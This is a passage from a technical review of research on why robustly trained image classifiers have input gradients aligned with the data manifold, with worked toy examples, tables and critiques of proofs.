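A standard network's input gradients align with the directions of the data early in training and then partly lose that alignment, as explained in the next section. The result of 0.31 therefore depends partly on how long the network trained. That run lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and stopping earlier would have given a higher fraction.

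In another run, Bordt and colleagues gave the digits random labels. Random labels are hard to memorise, so they trained for 3,000 epochs without dropout, a technique that hinders memorisation by disabling random units during training. The gradients still became related to the manifold. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a network learns some properties of the manifold without help from the labels.

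This makes sense because a network that memorises random labels must tell individual digits apart, and these digits differ only in their position on the manifold. The result also means that a tangent fraction above chance doesn't prove that a network has learned what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. This network could not learn that difference from random labels, yet its gradients were still related to the surface on which the digits lie.

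### Too little and too much robustness

Comparing one standard network with one robust network cannot show whether more robustness always means more alignment. Srinivas and colleagues varied the strength of robust training, from none to so much that accuracy collapsed. They trained ResNet-18 networks, which are smaller relatives of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and repeated the main experiments with ten random seeds. For robust training, they used the gradient-norm penalty, adversarial training, and ordinary training on noisy images, which they call randomized smoothing. In the supplement, they also used a penalty on the squared change in the output caused by noise in the image.

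For each network, they measured accuracy, the response to random on- and off-manifold perturbations of the same size, and how similar the network's gradient was to a diffusion model's score. They describe the results as falling into three regimes.

| Regime | Off-manifold response | On-manifold response | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Falling, but still above the on-manifold response | Roughly constant | High | Rising |
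| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below the on-manifold response | Roughly constant | Still high | Reaches its peak |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops steeply | Falling |

As the strength increases from zero, the network first becomes less sensitive to off-manifold changes, while its sensitivity to on-manifold changes barely drops. The gradient then resembles the score more closely. Past a certain strength, the network also stops responding to on-manifold changes. Some of these changes turn one class into another, so accuracy falls as the network stops responding to them.

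Similarity rose and fell in the same way across the objectives, including the gradient penalty, which involves neither noise nor averaging. This helps clarify the ambiguous smoothing experiment of Kaur and colleagues, because it shows that averaging over noisy copies is not needed for aligned gradients, even if it sometimes improves them.

Srinivas and colleagues used adversarial training on ImageNet-64x64, and similarity again rose and then fell. On full-size ImageNet, they used robust networks that others had trained, and similarity rose with robustness over the available range. They did not train excessively robust networks there, so the experiment could not show whether similarity eventually falls.

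Smaller gradients alone cannot explain the fall in similarity. Halving all of a network's logits halves its on- and off-manifold responses but leaves the direction of every gradient the same. If excessive training only shrank the logits in this way, the rescaled pictures of the gradients would not change, and neither would their similarity to the score. That similarity fell, so the gradients' directions must have changed too. The published curves do not include the tangent fraction, which could behave differently because a gradient can lie in the tangent space without resembling the score.

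The measurements don't fully justify the name "Bayes-aligned". Nobody has the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues used the diffusion model's score as a substitute for that classifier's gradients. The measurements do show that these networks' gradients looked most like the score at an intermediate strength, where accuracy was still high.

Generating images may benefit from more robustness than matching the score at a single photograph, because it involves repeatedly following a gradient over a long distance. Santurkar and colleagues generated their ImageNet images with a network that was only 45% accurate, and Kaur and colleagues got their most coherent objects with the largest amount of noise they tried. Neither study compared its networks with the score.

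### Are standard gradients above or below chance?

The weak regime is one side of the disagreement described earlier. On CIFAR-10, standard gradients fall below chance in the perturbation test, but Bordt and colleagues measured them above chance. Sebastian Bordt co-wrote both papers, but the later one does not discuss the difference.

The gap is small enough that a modest difference between the experiments could explain the conflict. On the digits, the standard network's fraction is three times the chance level, but on CIFAR-10 the gradients in the user study averaged 0.27, against a chance level of 0.22. A fraction of 0.20 would reverse the predicted order of the responses.

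The finite size of the perturbations might be sufficient by itself. Suppose that, near some uniform image in the two-pixel world, a network's output is

s + 10t²,

where s is the distance moved along the diagonal of real images and t is the distance away from it. On the diagonal, the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space, so its tangent fraction is 1. A step of length 0.05 changes the output by 0.05 along the diagonal and by 0.025 away from it. A step of length 0.2 changes the output by 0.2 along the diagonal and by 0.4 away from it. The order of the responses reverses at a length of 0.1, although the gradient at the starting image is the same throughout.

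A standard network could easily have this kind of curvature, because nothing in its training controls its output far from the data. Srinivas and colleagues repeated their test with perturbations of several sizes. The comparison with a gradient is fair only if the perturbations are small enough that doubling their length doubles the response.

Curvature of the manifold is a less promising explanation for the conflict. A step in a tangent direction ends slightly off a curved manifold, so the on-manifold measurement includes part of the off-manifold response. This would make the on-manifold response look larger than it is, but to explain the conflict, curvature would have to make it look smaller.

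The softmax may also contribute. Srinivas and colleagues define their classifiers as outputting probabilities, though they use logits for the gradients they compare with the score. If the perturbation test measured probabilities, a very confident standard network would barely respond to most small perturbations, and the average would depend mainly on the few large enough to reduce its confidence. Bordt and colleagues use logits, which do not level off in this way.

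The last possible explanation is the training data, since only the networks of Srinivas and colleagues could learn to use the fine texture that an autoencoder discards. This explanation fits the near-chance fractions that Peng and colleagues found in face-recognition networks.

Training data and perturbation size seem the most likely causes. An experiment could separate them by training the same architecture on original and on reconstructed photographs, then applying both measures to each network with smaller and smaller perturbations. There is stronger evidence that robust training shifts sensitivity towards the manifold than there is for where standard networks stand relative to chance. Both groups found this shift when they compared standard and robust networks under their own fixed conditions.

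### Using a robust network to explain a standard one

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) presents a method that uses the difference between standard and robust networks to make counterfactual images. These show how a picture would have to change for a classifier to give it another label, such as "dog" instead of "cat". With a standard classifier, searching directly for the smallest such change usually produces an adversarial example, which explains little because the picture still looks like a cat.

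The method explains standard classifiers and uses a separate robust ResNet-50 only to measure the distance between images. If v is a small change to an image and J is the matrix of derivatives of the robust network's hidden features with respect to the pixels, the squared distance is ‖Jv‖², summed over several layers with weights that offset their different sizes. Each row of J is an input gradient, but of a hidden feature instead of a class. The search has two phases:

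1. Encode the original photograph and an arbitrary example of the target class as codes for StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic images. Connect them by a chain of intermediate codes, and adjust the chain until the robust features change as gradually as possible from one generated image to the next.
2. Release the far end of the chain and add the standard classifier's loss for the target class. From time to time, cut the chain at the image closest to the original that already has the target label. The end point thus moves towards the original photograph and keeps its new label.

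The most relevant test for comparing standard and robust networks connects two images through a series of intermediate images, without using the classifier. When distances came from a standard ResNet-50's features, the intermediate images faded, changed in brightness or jumped between classes. With a robust ResNet-50, the transitions were smooth. This comparison isolates the effect of robust training well, but it relies on a few images.

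For full counterfactuals on a collection of animal faces, the robust method had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods. Its counterfactuals were also closer to the original photographs, with an LPIPS distance of 0.24 against 0.59. It changed the classifier's label in 95% of cases, about as often as the other methods (92% to 98%).

The evaluation also includes an alignment score for the direction from the original image to its counterfactual. In a robust network's feature space, the new method scored 0.91 and the best earlier method 0.47. In pixel space, the new method scored 0.65, while an earlier method built on pixel distances scored 0.82. Each method scored well in the geometry it used for its search, so a high score partly reflects the choice of geometry.

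Robust features cannot fully explain the method's success. If a change v barely affects them, ‖Jv‖² is close to zero, so the change adds almost nothing to the distance even when it fools the standard classifier. The distance alone would therefore allow some adversarial shortcuts. The generator makes these harder to reach by restricting the search to images it can produce. The search also starts from a real example of the target class, so it does not have to reach that class from the original photograph.

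## Why do standard gradients leave the data, and why does robust training bring them back?

A linear classifier with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the same input gradient at every point, its weight vector (w₁, w₂). In a simple example, the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, and the label y equals x₁. Gradient descent starts from the weights (0, 3) and minimises the average squared error, which here is (w₁ − 1)².

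The error does not depend on w₂, because every example has x₂ = 0. Training therefore moves w₁ from 0 to 1 and leaves w₂ at 3. The classifier then fits the data perfectly, but its gradient, (1, 3), has a tangent fraction of 1/√10, or 0.32, compared with a chance level of 0.71 for a line in a plane. The output reaches zero at (0.9, −0.3), only 0.32 from the example (1, 0).

Adding the penalty 0.1(w₁² + w₂²) to the error changes the solution to (0.91, 0), with a tangent fraction of 1. The second weight still has no effect on the error, so the penalty shrinks it to zero. The output now reaches zero at (0, 0), halfway between the two examples.

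The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so this weight penalty also penalizes the gradient norm. With this penalty, the optimal weights are a combination of the training examples, so if the examples lie in a flat subspace, the gradient does too. Srinivas and colleagues use this linear case to support their explanation of robust gradients. Deep networks and photographs are more complicated, and researchers have proposed several other reasons why standard gradients leave the data.

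### Leftovers from the starting weights

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that a small nonlinear network behaves like the linear example. Its hidden neurons output zero when their input is negative, only its first layer is trained, and its data lie in a linear subspace. Each update to a neuron's weights is a combination of training examples, so the part of the weights at right angles to the subspace keeps its random starting value. With high probability, the gradient's off-manifold component then has length at least √(aℓ/2d), where a is the share of neurons active at the input and ℓ of the d input dimensions are off-manifold. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are off-manifold, the bound is 0.47. This is large for a gradient, because typical inputs in 1,000 dimensions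 are about √1,000 apart, so a gradient of about 0.03 along the data is enough to change the output by 1 between them.

If the off-manifold component of the gradient were only left over from the starting weights, two networks with different starting weights would have unrelated off-manifold components. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, prove this for the same kind of network and use it to explain decisions about text. They train extra networks from new starting weights, discard words with very long gradients, and keep those on which the networks' gradients agree most. In a negative film review, this picked out words about a poor story and an impossible plot, while the words with the longest gradients were neutral. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much of the off-manifold component is random.

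Other evidence suggests that some of the off-manifold component is not random. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which could not be explained if the component were unrelated across networks. But in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018), attacks transferred from a separate network succeeded much less often than direct attacks. Both findings would fit an off-manifold component that is partly shared between networks and partly specific to each one.

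Weight decay, a routine penalty on the squared weights, is another difficulty for this explanation. Melamed and colleagues show that it multiplies the leftover part by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. For the adversarially trained baseline CIFAR-10 networks in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 for about 39,000 steps before lowering the step size. These settings would shrink the leftovers to 14% of their starting size, and their optimiser's momentum would shrink them further. Such weight decay is also common in standard training. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but the calculation makes it doubtful that starting weights cause most of the noise in their gradients.

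### How training can add an off-manifold component

The leftover off-manifold part of the weights also doesn't explain why alignment declines late in training. In the flat case, this part stays fixed while the part along the data usually grows, so the tangent fraction should rise and then level off. Bordt and colleagues found that it rises and then falls in a standard network, so something must increase the off-manifold component or reduce the tangent component as training continues.

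Gradients can leave the data when the data manifold is curved. Training on an example moves a linear classifier's weights along that example's vector. This vector lies in the tangent space if the data lie on a line through the origin, but is perpendicular to it if they lie on a circle around the origin.

A slightly larger dataset reproduces the rise and fall. Let 90% of the examples be the earlier ones, (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The other 10% lie on the vertical axis, at (0, 0.5) with label 1 and (0, −0.5) with label −1. The tangent direction is horizontal at the common examples and vertical at the rare ones. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 gives these results:

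| Stage | Weights | Mean tangent fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.71 |
| After 30 steps | (0.95, 0.24) | 0.90 |
| Fully trained, no penalty | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.49 |
| Fully trained, with the 0.1 penalty | (0.90, 0.40) | 0.86 |

Training fits the common examples first, which aligns the gradient with the data at most points. It then slowly raises the second weight to fit the rare examples, which adds an off-manifold component to the gradient at every common example. The penalty mostly prevents this, because a large second weight increases the penalty but helps fit only a tenth of the data. The penalised classifier still classifies every example correctly.

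This matches the decline on the digits, which adversarial training also prevented. But it is an illustration, and deep networks could behave differently. A deep network can have different gradients at different images, so fitting one image does not necessarily disturb the gradient at another. Some disturbance is likely, though, because the network uses the same weights for every image.

### Does a low loss make the gradient perpendicular?

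Stutz and colleagues offer an explanation for why the loss gradient leaves the data manifold. Suppose training has made the loss constant along the manifold near an image x. Any nearby image x′ on the manifold then has the same loss as x, so by the mean value theorem, the gradient at some point on the straight line between them is perpendicular to x′ − x. As x′ approaches x, the direction of x′ − x becomes tangent to the manifold. This holds for every tangent direction, so the gradient at x is perpendicular to the whole tangent space.

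"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" tests whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. It uses generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with six continuous parameters for shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each letter. Because the images were generated this way, it was possible to search for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was nearly always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the length of the perturbation. The paper concludes that adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction.

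But almost any direction in 784 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a six-dimensional manifold. The off-manifold part of a random perturbation has, on average, 99.6% of the perturbation's length. The standard network on Bordt and colleagues' digits has an average tangent fraction of 0.31, and even a perturbation with that fraction would have 95% of its length off the manifold. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that the loss gradient has an unusually small tangent part.

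There is also a gap between a constant loss and a nearly constant one. In a two-class network, let m be the correct logit minus the other and p the probability of the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p)∇m.

If p = 0.999, the factor of 0.001 makes the loss change very little along the manifold, but it shrinks the off-manifold component of the gradient by the same proportion, so the tangent fraction is still that of ∇m. A low loss therefore makes the gradient perpendicular to the manifold only if the logit difference stops changing along the manifold.

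The loss is unlikely to be flat along the data everywhere. Stutz and colleagues themselves found adversarial examples on the manifold, such as a handwritten 8 that had lost its tail, and near these the loss must rise along the manifold. The loss gradients that Peng and colleagues measured in face-recognition networks had tangent fractions slightly above chance rather than near zero. Flatness along the data may contribute to off-manifold loss gradients, but it explains little about logit gradients, which most of the comparisons use.

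### Noise from the architecture

Some gradient noise exists before any training. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that, in networks with random weights, gradients at different inputs become less alike as depth increases. In a plain network with L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, which is less than one in ten million at 24 layers. In residual networks, where connections carry a layer's input past the layer, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L with suitable normalisation.

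This analysis applies only before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training proceeds. It also concerns how gradients vary between inputs, not whether they follow the data. For example, the linear classifier with gradient (1, 3) has perfectly correlated gradients, but they point mostly off the manifold.

Downsampling affects the gradient image more directly. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 by 16 image. A convolution with a 2 by 2 kernel moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the kernel's four entries. If three entries are 1 and one is −1, the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each 2 by 2 block and 1 at the others, a regular pattern that does not depend on the image.

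If the only real images were uniform grey ones, this gradient would have a tangent fraction of 0.5, and the pattern would account for 75% of its squared length. The function's output still depends on the pattern. Lowering each pixel by 0.1 reduces the output by 12.8, but changing each pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its gradient reduces it by 25.6.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of noise in full-size networks by measuring how much of each gradient map is fine detail. In a ResNet-50, this share jumped at each max-pooling step. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so it passes the gradient back to just one position. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, reduced the fine detail.

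They also removed the finest detail from the gradient and could still predict, almost as well as with the full gradient, how the output would change when the input changed. Much of the visible static therefore seems to matter little for the changes they tested, although an adversary can choose a change that exploits it.

Differentiation also amplifies rapid variation in a network's output. Adding the ripple 0.01 sin(100t) to an output changes it by at most 0.01, but changes its derivative by up to 1. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a general version of this and shows that averaging over perturbed inputs dampens rapid variation. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 reduces the ripple's contribution to the derivative by a factor of more than 100,000. *DAVE* (2026) uses such averaging to remove fine-grained artefacts from explanations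 of vision transformers, though it averages a modified quantity instead of the raw gradient.

Bordt and colleagues measured tangent fractions of 0.31 for standard gradients and 0.68 for robust gradients in networks with the same layers, so architecture cannot explain the difference. Architecture can, however, affect how much noise robust training has to remove.

### Alignment and robustness as one quantity

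Srinivas and colleagues start from the earlier theorem on very small noise. Under this theorem, the network's average squared response to the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by its average squared response to all of the noise, equals ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², where g is the gradient and g_off is its off-manifold component. They call a network relatively off-manifold robust when this ratio is small. In the linear example, the ratio is 9/10 for the weights (1, 3) and 0 for (0.91, 0).

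The proof is a first-order Taylor expansion, which requires only that the output is differentiable and its gradient is not zero. The result therefore holds for every such network, even an untrained or inaccurate one. It shows that robust networks have aligned gradients because they are relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise, but it does not explain that insensitivity. Robustness does not in general imply a small ratio either, because shrinking all logits equally weakens every response but leaves the ratio unchanged.

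Recent papers differ in how much they conclude from the theorem. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* takes it to mean that training a classifier to be more robust off the manifold than on it forces the gradients to lie approximately in the tangent space. This claim is too strong, because the robust digit network's gradient was still 47 degrees from the tangent space even though the network responded much more weakly to off-manifold noise. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct training data from a network, more cautiously calls the geometric account "a possible explanation".

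### Why the penalty favours the directions of the data

The step with real explanatory force is an argument about the training objective. The on- and off-manifold parts of a gradient are perpendicular, so a gradient-norm penalty splits exactly:

λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖².

The penalty applies equally to both parts of the gradient, but the rest of the loss limits how small the on-manifold part can get. The network must give different outputs to images of different classes, so its output has to change along the manifold between them. If the outputs for two images have to differ by 1 and a path of length 5 along the manifold connects the images, the on-manifold gradient must average at least 0.2 along that path. Reducing it further makes the labels harder to fit. The off-manifold part has no such minimum, because the loss on the data depends only on the outputs at points on the manifold.

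This has a short proof if the classifier can be any smooth function and the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold. Given any classifier f with an off-manifold gradient at real images, we can build another that first moves an input to the nearest point on the manifold, which is well defined near the manifold, and then applies f. At every real image, the new classifier has the same output and on-manifold gradient as f, but its off-manifold gradient is zero. It fits the labels equally well and has a lower penalty, so f cannot be optimal.

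Such a classifier can remain confident far from the data. With the weights (0.91, 0), the point (1, 1,000) gets the same output as (1, 0). *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes adversarial examples to this kind of misplaced confidence. It argues that the set of inputs a network assigns to a class has far too many dimensions, so that almost any image is close to it, and finds that this set has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. Both accounts can hold for a network whose output is flat near the data and whose confidence falls farther from it, but the penalty on gradients at real images encourages only the flatness.

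The split also doesn't determine which directions along the data the gradient should use. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a linear model gives zero weight to any feature uncorrelated with the label, but that isn't always true when features are correlated with each other. Suppose x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise independent of the label. Then x₂ is uncorrelated with y, yet the weights (1, −1) recover y exactly.

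### From the split to the three regimes

The linear example shows how stronger penalties can lead to the three regimes that Srinivas and colleagues observed. These are the results of 1,000 steps of size 0.05 from the weights (0, 3):

| Penalty λ | On-manifold weight | Off-manifold weight | Tangent fraction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.0001 |
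| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

A weak penalty reduces the off-manifold weight and barely affects the on-manifold weight. A moderate one removes the off-manifold weight while the fit remains good. A very strong penalty can reduce the gradient further only by shrinking the on-manifold weight, which worsens the fit. Srinivas and colleagues derived this last prediction from the split before testing it, and in their experiments accuracy dropped as the on-manifold response fell.

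On the same data, adversarial training changes the weights more abruptly as ε grows. The worst perturbation of length ε raises the squared error to (|1 − w₁| + ε‖w‖)². Minimising this sets w₂ to 0 for any positive ε and keeps w₁ at 1 as long as ε is below 1. Once ε exceeds 1, which is half the distance between the classes, w₁ also drops to 0 and the classifier is useless.

With unlimited training, however, even the weakest penalty would remove the off-manifold weight, so the table shows a weak regime only because training stops after 1,000 steps. In real networks, this regime may have another cause. If the autoencoder leaves out fine texture that helps predict the label, "off-manifold" sensitivity helps fit the data, and a weak penalty won't remove it as easily. Training for much longer at a fixed weak penalty could distinguish these explanations, because sensitivity should keep falling only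 if it remained because training stopped early.

The table also doesn't reproduce the fall in similarity to the score under excessive training, since its tangent fraction stays at 1. Adding a second on-manifold feature suggests a reason for the fall. Suppose the label is the sum of two independent features with variances of 1 and 0.01. Without a penalty, the best weights are (1, 1), but with λ = 0.1 they are (0.91, 0.09). The penalty turns the gradient about 39 degrees away from the ideal direction, but the gradient stays in the tangent space. Strong robust training may likewise remove weaker but real features first, which would make the gradient less like the score even if its tangent fraction remained high.

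### Training on noisy images

Training for randomized smoothing has no explicit penalty, but noise in the training images can act as one. In the linear example, noise with variance s in each coordinate raises the expected squared error by s(w₁² + w₂²). With s = 0.1, this equals the original penalty, so the solution is again (0.91, 0). Noise moves the examples off the line, so the second weight affects the error.

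Pang and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Let R(s) be the average loss when the images contain Gaussian noise with variance s in every pixel. Then

dR/ds = ½ E[∇log p_net(y|x) · ∇log p_data(x|y)],

where the average is over noisy images x and their labels y. The first vector is the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives the correct label. The second is the score of the noisy images of that class. For small s, training on noise therefore adds approximately s times this quantity to the ordinary loss.

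Because training lowers the loss, this term favours a negative inner product, which unexpectedly pushes the gradient towards *minus* the class score, in the direction of less typical images. Pang and colleagues state the minus sign and count the theorem as evidence that robust learning has generative properties. But taken literally, the theorem does not explain why following a smoothed network's gradient produces more typical images of a class.

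Integration by parts turns the right-hand side into half the average of the loss's summed second derivatives, so noise penalises curvature. If the network's probabilities are correct, this average curvature equals the average of ‖∇log p_net(y|x)‖². Near a good fit, small noise therefore acts like a gradient-norm penalty of strength s/2, and the on- and off-manifold split applies to it too. The inner product in the theorem is then positive on average, so the gradient of a correct classifier tends to agree with the class score. The noise term penalises the size of that gradient, while fitting the labels preserves the part that helps predict them.

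Pang and colleagues modify the adversarial training objective. They compare the network's output at a perturbed image with the true label probabilities at that image, instead of the label probabilities of the original image. To first order, and with an assumption about the direction of the network's errors, their objective adds a term proportional to the average length of the difference between the network's gradient and the true one. Minimising this term would therefore align the two gradients.

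Ordinary adversarial training is linked to this objective only by a bound. Pushing the ordinary adversarial loss towards zero drives the modified loss towards a constant that measures how much the true probabilities vary within the permitted distance. If they vary at all, a network trained too hard becomes flatter than the truth, which resembles the excessive regime. Pang and colleagues do not claim that their explanations are conclusive. (Reading adversarial training as a form of energy-based learning leads to a separate explanation.)

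### How much has been proved for nonlinear networks?

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness. They suggest that simplifying assumptions about the network might turn the penalty split into a proof. The short proof above allows any smooth function, but a particular network may be unable to represent the classifier constructed in the proof, and gradient descent may not find it.

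Melamed and colleagues prove that, in their two-layer network, a penalty on the weights shrinks an upper bound on the off-manifold gradient at every step. The result covers a nonlinear network, but it assumes that the data lie on a flat manifold and that only one layer is trained, and it concerns weight decay instead of adversarial training. They leave curved manifolds as an open problem. In their experiments with a three-layer network on simplified MNIST digits, smaller initial weights in the first layer made off-manifold attacks harder and had almost no effect on attacks along the manifold.

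*DeepDefense* (2025) gives a result for general differentiable networks, but it concerns input alignment rather than tangent alignment. If the loss gradient is a multiple of the image, a small perturbation perpendicular to the image leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Like the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, this follows from a Taylor expansion and links a property of the gradient to a property of the response. It does not show whether ordinary robust training produces either property. Its condition can also conflict with tangent alignment. For data on a circle centered at the origin, each input vector is perpendicular to the tangent space, so a network that met the condition with a nonzero gradient would have a tangent fraction of zero.

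## Would a perfect classifier have gradients along the data?

Whether robust training brings a network closer to the ideal depends on an ideal classifier's gradient. The usual ideal is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image.

If real images lay exactly on a thin surface, images away from it would have no true class probabilities, so this classifier's off-manifold gradient would be undetermined. Srinivas and colleagues therefore consider slightly perturbed images, whose probability density is positive everywhere. The ideal gradient then exists at every point, but it depends on the perturbation.

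### The gradient as a difference of scores

By Bayes' rule,

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x).

The overall frequency of a class, p(y), does not depend on the image x, so differentiating with respect to x gives

∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x).

The ideal gradient is the score of the class minus the score of all images together. The score of all images together is the average of the class scores, with each class j weighted by its probability p(j|x). With two classes, the gradient of the log-odds, log p(1|x) − log p(2|x), is the difference between the two class scores.

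The identity does not determine a perfect classifier's logit gradients, which can change without affecting any probability.

The denoiser formula makes the identity easier to picture. Let D(x) be the best estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image x, and D_y(x) the best estimate for someone who also knows the class y. Each score is the estimate minus x, divided by σ², so x cancels:

∇log p(y|x) = (D_y(x) − D(x)) / σ².

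The ideal gradient is therefore the change in the best reconstruction when the class becomes known. If a blurred patch could be a beak or a twig, learning that the picture shows a bird makes the reconstructed patch more beak-like, and the gradient shows that change. People might recognise features in such a gradient even if it doesn't lie in a tangent space.

### Signal and distractor

Srinivas and colleagues go further and present a theorem that the gradients of Bayes-optimal classifiers lie on what they call the signal manifold. They use a mask to divide each image into the signal, which is the pixels the mask keeps, and the distractor, which is the pixels it removes. The distractor's distribution must be independent of the label, and the masks must keep as few pixels as possible on average. If someone photographs cats and dogs against the same mix of backgrounds, the animal is the signal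 and the background is the distractor.

The proof has two steps:

1. Every class score lies in the tangent space of the data manifold, so any combination of class scores does too.
2. The distractor part of the score is the same vector d for every class. Its weighted average over the classes is also d, so the identity gives d − d = 0 on the distractor pixels.

The ideal gradient would therefore be tangent to the data and zero on the background. Srinivas and colleagues also hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.

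Some datasets have no useful split. In plain MNIST, the whole digit helps to identify the label and the background is always zero, so everything is signal. In a large collection of varied classes, the background often helps to identify the label too. For example, if a dataset mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, no set of pixels is independent of the label. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a definition based on subspaces instead of pixels might avoid the problem.

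Their definition is also too weak for the second step. Suppose x₁ = y + n + e and x₂ = n, where the label y is +1 or −1, and n and e are independent normal noise with variances 1 and 0.1. The second pixel is independent of the label, so the mask removes it as a distractor. Yet the gradient of the ideal log-odds is (20, −20), because a perfect classifier uses x₂ to subtract the noise n from x₁. Similarly, a photograph's background could help a classifier by revealing the colour of the light that also falls on the animal. The distractor terms cancel only if the distractor is independent of the label given the signal.

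### Which way do the class scores point?

The first step of the proof has a different problem. Srinivas and colleagues write that class scores are tangent to the data manifold "by definition", because the class distributions define the manifold. But the proof uses the scores of the perturbed images, and at low noise these point mostly back towards the manifold.

Suppose, for example, that the clean data lie on the horizontal axis and the noise has standard deviation σ. The density of the noisy data is a function of x₁ times a normal density in x₂, so the vertical part of the score is −x₂/σ². A typical noisy point lies about σ from the axis, where this part has length about 1/σ. As the noise shrinks, the vertical part grows without limit, while the horizontal part approaches the slope of the log-density along the axis.

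*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* proves that the perpendicular part also dominates at any point near, but not on, a smooth, compact manifold if the data density on the manifold is smooth and never zero. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the pull towards the manifold equals the distance to it divided by the noise variance, while the remaining terms stay bounded.

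Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025), in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, plot the score field for data on two thin crescents and show that it is nearly perpendicular to them. When they added large errors to the score, the generated points shifted along the crescents but did not leave them. They show that, under suitable conditions, a pull towards the data is enough to produce this stability.

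So the class scores are not tangent, but the theorem's conclusion can still hold because the gradient of the log-odds depends only on their difference. Suppose both classes lie along the horizontal axis, with means of 1 and −1, a horizontal standard deviation of 1 and a vertical standard deviation (thickness) of 0.1. At the point (0.5, 0.1), the class scores are (0.5, −10) and (−1.5, −10), with tangent fractions of 0.05 and 0.15. Their difference is (2, 0), which has a tangent fraction of 1.

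The cancellation matters for the similarity measurements described earlier. Srinivas and colleagues replace the ideal gradient with a score, arguing that both lie on the same manifold. In the example, however, the cosine between the first class's score and the ideal gradient is only 0.05. The mismatch may be smaller at the higher noise levels they used. Still, the identity suggests that the difference between the scores of a class-conditional and an unconditional diffusion model would be a more direct reference.

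The cancellation also works on a curved surface if the noise is small. The pull towards the surface is the same for both classes, and so, to leading order, are the terms that depend on the surface's shape. What remains is the slope of the log-ratio of the two class densities along the surface, which is tangent. But the classes must share both the surface and the thickness of the data around it. Changing the example shows how much this matters:

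| Arrangement of the two classes | Log-odds gradient at (0.5, 0.1) | Tangent fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Same line, both with thickness 0.1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Same line, thicknesses 0.1 and 0.2 | (2, −7.5) | 0.26 |
| Parallel lines 0.2 apart, both with thickness 0.1 | (2, 20) | 0.10 |

If the classes have different thicknesses around the line, a point's distance from the line helps predict its class, so a perfect classifier uses that distance. If the classes lie along parallel lines, the side on which the point lies helps predict its class.

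### A valid cue that noise removes

The parallel lines show that having gradients aligned with the data is different from being correct. This example was invented for this report. The two classes are equally likely and have means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Each class has a standard deviation of 1 along x₁ and 0.1 along x₂. Either coordinate alone identifies the class with 84% accuracy, and a perfect classifier combines them to reach 92%.

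For normal distributions with the same spread, the gradient of the log-odds is the difference between the means, with each coordinate divided by its variance. Here, that is (2/1, 0.2/0.01) = (2, 20). With x₁ as the tangent direction, the ideal gradient has a tangent fraction of 0.10, far below the chance level of 0.71.

Training on noisy inputs changes the optimum. Noise with standard deviation 1 raises the variances to 2 and 1.01, so the best log-odds gradient becomes about (1, 0.2). The table gives results for several noise levels, including accuracy after an adversary moves every point by 0.2 in the worst direction.

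| Training noise | Optimal gradient | Tangent fraction | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 20) | 0.10 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.1 | (1.98, 10) | 0.19 | 91% | 66% |
| 0.3 | (1.83, 2) | 0.68 | 86% | 79% |
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 0.98 | 85% | 79% |

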